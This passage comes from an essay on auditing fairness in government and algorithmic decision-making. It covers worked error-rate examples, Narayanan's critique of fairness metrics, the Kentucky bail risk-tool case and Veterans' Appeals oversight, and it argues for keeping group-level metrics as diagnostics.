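Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 files from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Law requires one answer | 800 | 800 |
| Officials decided these wrongly | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Law allows either answer | 200 | 200 |
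| Officials granted these | 140 (70%) | 80 (40%) |

Forcing a single label onto the open files can change which group appears worse off. If a narrow majority of reviewers would grant all of them, the 60 refusals in group A and 120 in group B count as errors, and the overall error rates are 14 per cent for group A and 20 per cent for group B. If a narrow majority would refuse them all, the grants count as errors instead, and the rates are 22 and 16 per cent. The officials' decisions are the same in both cases.

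The agency should instead report the rows separately. Where the law required one answer, officials made mistakes equally often for both groups, but they used their discretion in group A's favour. No individual refusal in the open files was unlawful on its merits, but the 30-point gap needs an explanation. It may be innocent, since group A's open cases could have been closer to a clear grant. If five reviewers read each file, the agency could help readers check this by publishing how many files split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. Where reviewers cannot agree whether a file is open, the agency can calculate the results both ways and publish the range.

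A standard that leaves out cases where the law allows more than one outcome can miss bias. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, reviewers count only undebatable errors, which respects judges' discretion. But a judge could resolve every debatable point against one group of veterans and still have a perfect record.

### Whether to keep the metrics

All this work still treats fairness as a property of decisions that an analyst can measure. Narayanan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks much of the field is asking the wrong question. An algorithm is one part of an organization that also sets goals, writes policies, hears objections and gives its staff discretion. He considers it close to a category error to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair, because its statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

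In Kentucky, the introduction of a risk tool benefited white defendants more than Black ones. The tool was no more biased than the judges, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. A test of the tool's error rates would not have predicted this gap. Within a county, both groups gained about equally. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its release rate rises by 20 points for everyone. An urban county has 500 of each, and its rate rises by 5 points. Across both counties, the release rate rises by about 15 points for white defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants.

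Narayanan also argues that unequal treatment is only one kind of injustice. If ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they had not committed yet. When welfare agencies wrongly accuse people of fraud, the lack of an explanation or an appeal may do more harm than a statistical disparity. Agencies resist providing explanations and appeals because they require staff, which reduces the savings from automation. The size of the gap a society should tolerate is a political question and cannot be settled with a formula. He therefore wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies" as a whole, using the methods of social science.

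Legal scholars Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2027) similarly argue in *The New Due Process* that due process must cover the institutional arrangements that make decisions accurate across large numbers of cases, as well as each person's right to be heard. The veterans' cases support this argument, since many veterans never use the procedures open to them.

Narayanan is right that a satisfactory metric does not make a system fair, but his Kentucky example is also a good argument for keeping metrics. Researchers had to compare release rates by race and county to discover that the judges' responses differed. The example is a reason to measure group differences in the decisions that people finally receive, instead of testing only the tool.

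Officials' discretion needs this kind of check as much as algorithms do. GAO found that the Board of Veterans' Appeals did not assess whether its judges decided consistently, and the Board rejected a recommendation to study the matter. An agency that stops measuring has less evidence when someone complains, and it does not become more attentive to individual cases.

Narayanan accepts a limited role for metrics. He and his textbook co-authors describe them as diagnostics that may alert people to discrimination, never as constraints a system must satisfy. Discrimination law treats a gap between groups in a similar way, as a reason to demand justification. Ragnedda and Ruiu, who also take a middle position, want audits to report group error rates and to establish who chose the system's goal, who controls the system, who bears its errors and who can contest a decision.

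An agency that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if no real gap exists. It should look for gaps that persist or are large enough to matter, and review files before changing any decisions. The people affected may want a lower alarm threshold than experts do. In *I think this is fair* (2026), Luo, Nakao and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model. The participants set stricter limits than experts usually do. The study was small and covered a different field, but it is a reason not to leave the threshold to the agency's statisticians.

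Fairness metrics can also miss a real disparity. Ragnedda and Ruiu discuss the American health systems that chose patients for extra care by predicted spending. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An audit that used spending as the true outcome could have missed this completely. An agency therefore needs to re-adjudicate some randomly chosen files even when its metrics show no gap, and it should use reviewers whose own performance does not depend on the result.
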